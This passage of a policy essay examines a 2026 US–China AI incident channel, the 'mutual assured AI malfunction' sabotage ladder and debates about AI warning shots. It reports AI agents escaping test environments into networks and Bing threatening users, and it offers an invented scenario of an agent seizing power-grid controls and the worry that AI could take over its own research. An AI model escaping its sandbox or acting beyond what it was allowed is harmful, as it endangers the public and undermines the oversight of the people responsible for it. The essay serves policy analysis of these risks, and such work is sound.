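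Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the 25th the White House announced a dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and Beijing confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "artificial intelligence", and it promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

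The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought such working-level arrangements could stop problems from escalating. The military memorandum is at least as relevant to the ship incident as the AI channel, because the danger was a confrontation between American forces and a Chinese crew.

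Much of the detail was still to come. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote on 2 October that the negotiators had been short of time and planned to take up specific questions in November. It expected them to discuss three subjects:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to
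- how to bring other countries into the discussion

The last one conflicts with Kratsios's warning about global governance. The second would also make a voluntary channel more like an obligation, and nothing in the White House announcement suggests that the Americans have accepted that.

On 3 October, a week after both governments announced the alert system, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something the Americans were going to propose. Bessent may have been referring to the detailed rules, which the two sides had not settled.

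### The November dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He said the two governments would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

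Pre-release testing was the most ambitious item because it could affect what companies do before an incident. But Bessent spoke of exchanging testing practices, not requiring them. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing or human control over important decisions.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue.

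It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 17 November, the day before the leaders' meetings began, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the exchange as scheduled for that month and reported no result in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin. Neither government appears to have announced a result since. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If they held a separate session, it produced no public agreement on how the channel should work.

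Other disputes may have pushed AI safety aside. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen for a business summit, told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

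### What the channel leaves undefined

EconoTimes found that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. By contrast, the 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route and equipment, and the line opened ten weeks after the signing. About ten weeks have passed since the September announcement, and neither government appears to have said that the AI channel is working.

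The lack of a threshold matters because governments may interpret the same event differently. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice or shared understanding of how to respond. Either government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even these.

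The 2026 cases show how much depends on the missing definitions. The Australian breach involved an American model and a third country, so Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. The ship incident began with a wrong answer from a chatbot, and nobody lost control of a model. An American commander could in theory have asked Beijing about the cargo before sending a boarding party, but if the suspicion had been right, the question would have warned the smugglers.

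The channel would be most useful if an American AI agent under test got into a Chinese government network, or a Chinese agent into an American one. The responsible government could explain what had happened before the other retaliated. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could also blame a runaway agent. In 1961, CIA analysts saw the same weakness in the plan for a Moscow hotline.

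Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. The US Air Force was slow to tell McNamara about Captain Maultsby's stray U-2, and an AI company might be slower still, because it might not notice at once that one of its agents had left its test environment and might hesitate to report something that could hurt its business. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not shorten that delay, so the governments would also need rules requiring companies to report incidents quickly.

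Abiri considers the channel a good first step, but he makes the broader criticism that an alert system works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he sees American policy as an obstacle to that discussion.

### Whether the incidents caused the channel

The agent break-ins probably helped bring about the channel. Bessent mentioned runaway agents when he explained what the talks were for, and he discussed the Hugging Face attack in the same interview. The proposal came within about two months of the attack becoming public, after talks in 2024 had produced nothing similar. But Bessent brought up Hugging Face to argue that AI companies are responsible for their products, and he did not say the attack had persuaded him to propose a channel.

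The case that the ship influenced the agreement is weaker. The Americans were already willing to discuss shared AI risks on 16 September, two days before CNN published its story. Some officials had known about the ship since the spring, so it could have influenced the proposal privately, but there is no public evidence that Bessent was one of them. The story came out a week before the agreement was announced and may have made it easier for both sides to finish it, because failing to agree on any kind of warning system would then have looked careless.

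The channel also has possible explanations that do not involve near misses. Models had become much more capable since 2024, and the two presidents were getting along better. They were holding their second summit of the year and wanted results to announce. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026. He could agree to a channel without restricting American companies. A government might well have proposed one that autumn even without the break-ins, although they gave it a ready example of the channel's purpose.

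In September 2026, Channel 4 News drew a parallel with the Cuban Missile Crisis. The comparison works best for the hotline, since that idea also existed before the crisis and required little of either side. It works less well for the leaders, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid, while there is no public sign that Trump or Xi knew about the ship while the boarding was being prepared, or that the break-ins frightened either of them.

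When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he said, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." He was being polite to his host, so the remark is weak evidence of what he believes about AI. But an incident channel is most useful when leaders are on worse terms, and the two governments have not yet shown that theirs would work then.

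## What an AI equivalent of the missile crisis would look like

An AI equivalent of the missile crisis could be a confrontation between governments. One might threaten to sabotage another's AI project, and the two might come close to war. It could also be an accident in which an AI system nearly causes mass harm that nobody intended. The missile crisis had some of each, since Kennedy chose to impose the quarantine, but a U-2 entered Soviet airspace without his ordering it to.

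An accident could also start a confrontation. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, warns that an AI system that goes rogue or falls into the wrong hands could start a war nobody wants. But an accident might alarm only the country where it happened, while a confrontation would alarm leaders on both sides.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some researchers expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The first country to have it might be able to dominate all the others, a position often called a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that rival countries might risk nuclear war to prevent this if they thought their survival was at stake.

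*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to keep such a race stable. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

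Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's rush to superintelligence threatens a state whatever the result, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and they could do so fairly easily. Nobody can defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understands this will expect an all-out bid for superintelligence to fail, and so will not make one. In their view, the great powers are already in this situation.

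They describe a ladder of actions that a government might take against a rival's project:

1. spying on the developers
2. secretly degrading the training of a model, through hackers or insiders
3. openly attacking data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons
4. bombing them
5. threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI, or widening the conflict

They want governments to explain this escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would put data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also advise against fortifying data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in the ABM Treaty of 1972 to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles.

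MAIM is closer to October 1962 than to ordinary nuclear deterrence in that a government must decide whether to attack a rival's system before it is ready. Kennedy faced that decision over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and General Sweeney could not promise to destroy them all. Similarly, a government that bombed a data centre could not be sure it had destroyed every copy of the model.

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is also discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but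 did not attempt it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A supporter of MAIM could answer that large data centres are easier to hit than buried enrichment plants, and that repeated delays might be enough.

Critics doubt that sabotage will stay easy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a well-funded project could improve its security and use AI to fix flaws in its own software. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, a government could attack a rival's project only with missiles, and it might bomb the wrong data centre because the rival had hidden the real project.

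Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that MAIM works only if every important decision-maker believes in it, and they cite Kennedy's remark that somebody always fails to get the word. The danger point would also shift as chips and algorithms improved, so a balance that held one year might not hold the next. Even so, they do not reject deterrence, because it might buy time for safety research and an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war. They could not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race was riskier.

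*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful about stability. It says that each side would need to be able to see and sabotage what the other was doing, and that governments could deliberately improve both abilities. However, if its rivals got better at sabotage, a government would also worry more about its own projects, including harmless ones.

People also disagree about whether such threats are legitimate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an article in AI Frontiers, they called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that sabotage would be self-defence, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare such attacks.

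Secret preparations do not deter anyone, because a rival has to know what would provoke an attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that no American office is responsible for deciding how the country would respond to hostile acts against its AI industry, such as sabotage or the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Washington has not worked out how it would escalate, Beijing can hardly know which acts would provoke an attack.

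Wildeford and Delaney (2025) write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the case for MAIM begins with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. If a lead in AI brought a large but temporary advantage, governments would have much less reason to risk war over it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to reduce the danger by making the American AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving data centres exposed. Mazarr similarly prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

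A frightened government would probably consider sabotage, as MAIM predicts. It is much less clear that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, especially while neither side has said publicly what it would attack and why.

### Two invented scenarios

Both of these scenarios are illustrations, and neither is a forecast.

In this scenario, an American company has handed nearly all of its research to AI agents. Chinese intelligence concludes that within weeks the company will have a model far beyond anything in China. Beijing privately demands that the company stop training the model and admit observers, and threatens to force a stop if Washington refuses. On the third day of the confrontation, the cooling fails at one of the company's data centres. Washington assumes that China has attacked and puts its Pacific forces on alert. Chinese officials had prepared a cyberattack but had not ordered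 it, and they cannot rule out that some of their hackers acted early. On the fifth day, engineers trace the failure to a faulty software update. The president announces a three-month pause, which he calls a safety review, and China secretly agrees to pause its own largest project.

In the accident, a company is testing how well an AI agent can find flaws in software. During a cold spell, the agent gets out of the test network and into the control systems of several American and Canadian electricity companies. It changes settings, and substations begin to shut down. An engineer working past the end of her shift recognises the pattern and disconnects the systems, minutes before the region would have lost power for weeks. Nobody dies, but investigators later estimate that the blackout could have killed thousands.

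The table compares both with the conditions under which nuclear near misses changed policy.

| Condition | Confrontation | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers learn of it in time | Yes, on both sides | Washington does if the company reports quickly, Beijing perhaps only from the news |
| A proposal is ready | For communication, but not for checking a pause | For reporting incidents and isolating tests |
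| Neither side accepts a serious disadvantage | Only if both pause | Yes for safer testing, no for one-sided limits on models |
| Both rivals are frightened | Probably | Probably not |
| Leaders think luck helped | Likely, once they hear about the update | Depends on how the inquiry treats the engineer's late shift |
| Leaders feel they have some control | Yes, either can back down | Yes |

The confrontation meets more of the conditions, but it would be a terrible way to learn and could teach the wrong lessons. Because China's pause is secret, Americans might conclude that their president had stood firm, as they did about Kennedy. Chinese officials might decide never to be behind again, as some Soviet officials did after Cuba.

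The accident would more likely lead to technical improvements, such as rules for isolating AI tests, much as NORAD got a separate test computer after its false alarms. These improvements would be useful, but they would not slow a race between the United States and China.

The most dangerous AI confrontation might begin in the Taiwan Strait rather than at a data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Taiwan is central to the production of advanced AI chips, so both governments would have an extra reason to fight over it.

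### The debate about warning shots

People who write about AI risk often use the term "warning shot" for an incident that reveals a larger danger but falls short of catastrophe. They disagree about what effect such an incident would have.

Some expect an AI crisis of this kind to force governments to act. On this view, people can know about a danger for years but not take it seriously until an event makes it feel real. Americans had heard about Soviet rockets but paid little attention until October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Within a year Congress had passed a law to fund scientific education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

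Others expect people to dismiss the incident. In a near miss the worst does not happen, so anyone who was not already worried can say the danger was exaggerated. Early failures will also tend to look clumsy, because the systems that cause them are still fairly weak. Petrov's superiors could treat his 1983 false alarm as a fault to correct, and an AI company can likewise fix a bug and move on. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny because it obviously could not carry out its threats. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments support this view, because people who escape harm by luck often treat their escape as proof of safety.

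A third group thinks a warning shot might speed up the race. They can cite Sputnik too, because the United States responded to it by competing harder. If criminals used AI to attack a power grid, electricity companies might buy more AI to defend themselves. If a rival's army used AI to win a battle, generals would want the same system.

Another, more modest view is that accidents matter mainly because engineers learn from them. Everyone already agrees that flying should be safe, so air crash investigators only need to find out which part failed. This view probably describes what happened after most nuclear false alarms, but it assumes that engineers will survive the accident and understand it.

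In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action:

- The event is likely to happen.
- It happens while there is still time to respond.
- It makes a strong impression on people.
- It happens suddenly, so that people do not get used to it by degrees.
- It surprises them enough to make them reconsider.
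- They attribute it to AI.
- It turns them against further AI development, instead of making them want more.
- A workable response is available, and people in a position to promote it support it.

The researchers applied most of these criteria to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on essential services, and concluded that there might never be a warning shot that produced an adequate response. They were arguing against waiting for one, so they had reason to stress the difficulties, but several of their points are convincing. If someone used AI to create a pandemic, it might never be possible to prove it, given that scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Governments would also want AI to help develop treatments.

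Earlier cyberattacks suggest that how people experience an attack matters more than how serious it is technically. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the outage made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, reached only its billing systems. But the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

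People would have felt almost nothing in the invented accident because the engineer prevented the blackout. The electricity companies might have blamed the weather at first. By the time investigators identified the agent, much of the public would have lost interest.

The eight criteria set a high standard, however, because their purpose is to stop superintelligence. The missile crisis helped to produce the hotline even though it did not turn either government against nuclear weapons. An AI incident could lead to something similar without turning people against AI. The break-ins of 2026 fit this pattern. Politicians did not dismiss them, but so far they have contributed only to an incident channel and some unpassed bills, not to any limit on what companies may build.

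### Differences from 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev could picture a nuclear war partly because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima. No AI system has destroyed a city, so leaders may find an AI disaster harder to imagine.

Hydrogen bomb tests helped leaders picture nuclear war, and AI companies can also demonstrate dangerous abilities without causing a disaster. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk, leading to an executive order on oversight of advanced models. The release also worried Chinese specialists. Demonstrations convey the danger of hacking well, because everyone can see the ability and imagine the harm. They are less convincing for loss of control, because a demonstration safe enough to perform will not look like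 what people fear.

Private companies also play a much larger part than they did in 1962. Kennedy could order the Air Force to stop flying near the Soviet Union, but a president may not know what an AI company is testing, and may be reluctant to restrain a company whose success he considers a national interest.

The delay in reporting Maultsby's flight showed that government ownership did not guarantee control in 1962 either. Governments can also require companies to give officials access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with AI developers, already has agreements to evaluate leading American models before release. So this difference is mostly a matter of law and could shrink. But Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting inside both countries still underdeveloped.

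Telling whether a government ordered an attack is a harder problem. Baptista and Chen (2026) explain in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide which had happened.

The ExComm faced a version of this when it wrongly assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack on Major Anderson's plane. Kennedy gained time to find out more by not retaliating, and a leader could do the same after an AI incident. But Khrushchev could at least ask his officers what they had done. A government whose AI agent had broken into a foreign network might need days to discover that this had happened, or why. MAIM would add to the confusion because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, training runs are unpredictable enough to hide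 many cyberattacks. An ordinary failure could therefore look like sabotage, as in the invented confrontation.

Governments would also find it harder to check an agreement on software than one on missiles. The United States could watch from planes and ships as the Soviet missiles left Cuba, but a company can copy a model in secret. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers.

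Still, the most advanced AI may continue to need huge data centres, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider relatively easy to monitor, though they add that more efficient algorithms could change this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a facility's code on site and report only whether it was creating a dangerous model, which might keep the facility's secrets safe. They admit that this is speculative, and each side would have to trust the inspector. In 1963, governments could agree to ban the nuclear tests they could detect from afar, but not underground tests. Similarly, a limit on very large data centres might be possible well before a limit on particular models.

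The most serious difference is that people might not be able to recover from the first major failure. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI systems that take over AI research and design their own successors. They warn that there may be "only one chance to get this right", because people who lost control could not go back to a safer system.

A full nuclear war would not have left much chance to learn either, which is why near misses mattered. Weaker AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways first, and the incidents of 2026 are examples. People can also study a danger before testing it. Before the first atomic explosion, scientists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable limit at about three in a million. The calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead.

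Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Time may also be short. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research could fit ten years of AI progress into one. At that speed, the eight months between the missile crisis and the hotline agreement would amount to almost seven years of progress. The response might be too late even if the warning came in time, so this objection is only partly answered.

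### What specialists want to have ready

The hotline and the test ban were possible in 1963 because people had worked on both before the crisis. Several groups are trying to prepare similar measures for AI.

In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen report their main recommendations:

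- Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare.
- He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different things.
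- He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's automatic defence could look like an attack to the other.

Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, supports red lines that both countries recognise, and thinks the countries could begin by ranking the risks, as Sisson has suggested. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals, but the proposals build on the 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they would not require either country to give up its lead in AI. But a ban on autonomous attacks would be hard to verify. It might be useful mainly because a government that detected such an attack would have more reason to suspect an accident.

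Specialists disagree about whether the military or civilian agencies should run a crisis hotline. Jiang wants a military line, while Elmgren and Koh, writing before the September agreement, preferred civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily. Calls on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, about four times as long as Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took to reach the White House. American calls on the separate line between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

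Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events that need an urgent, large-scale response because an AI system is endangering life or property. They would leave clearly hostile acts by the other government to other channels. That makes political sense, but it would create a problem in the invented confrontation, where Washington wrongly believed that China had caused the cooling failure. A military line might therefore also be needed.

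A new line might not solve the problem if Chinese officials do not want to use it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* adds that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

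Regular contact might help. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two sides exchange routine messages between emergencies, as hotline operators do when they send each other poems and stories. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose standing talks modelled on the two militaries' meetings about safety at sea. They think such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking.

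Talking would not limit anyone's AI. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. She does not count it as arms control because it includes no way to verify or enforce it. Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons, and has started a project to find some that Washington and Beijing might accept.

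The proposals are least developed on verification, which the hypothetical confrontation would need most. If the two presidents agreed to pause their largest AI projects, they could announce it within minutes, but neither would have a tested way to check that the other had stopped.
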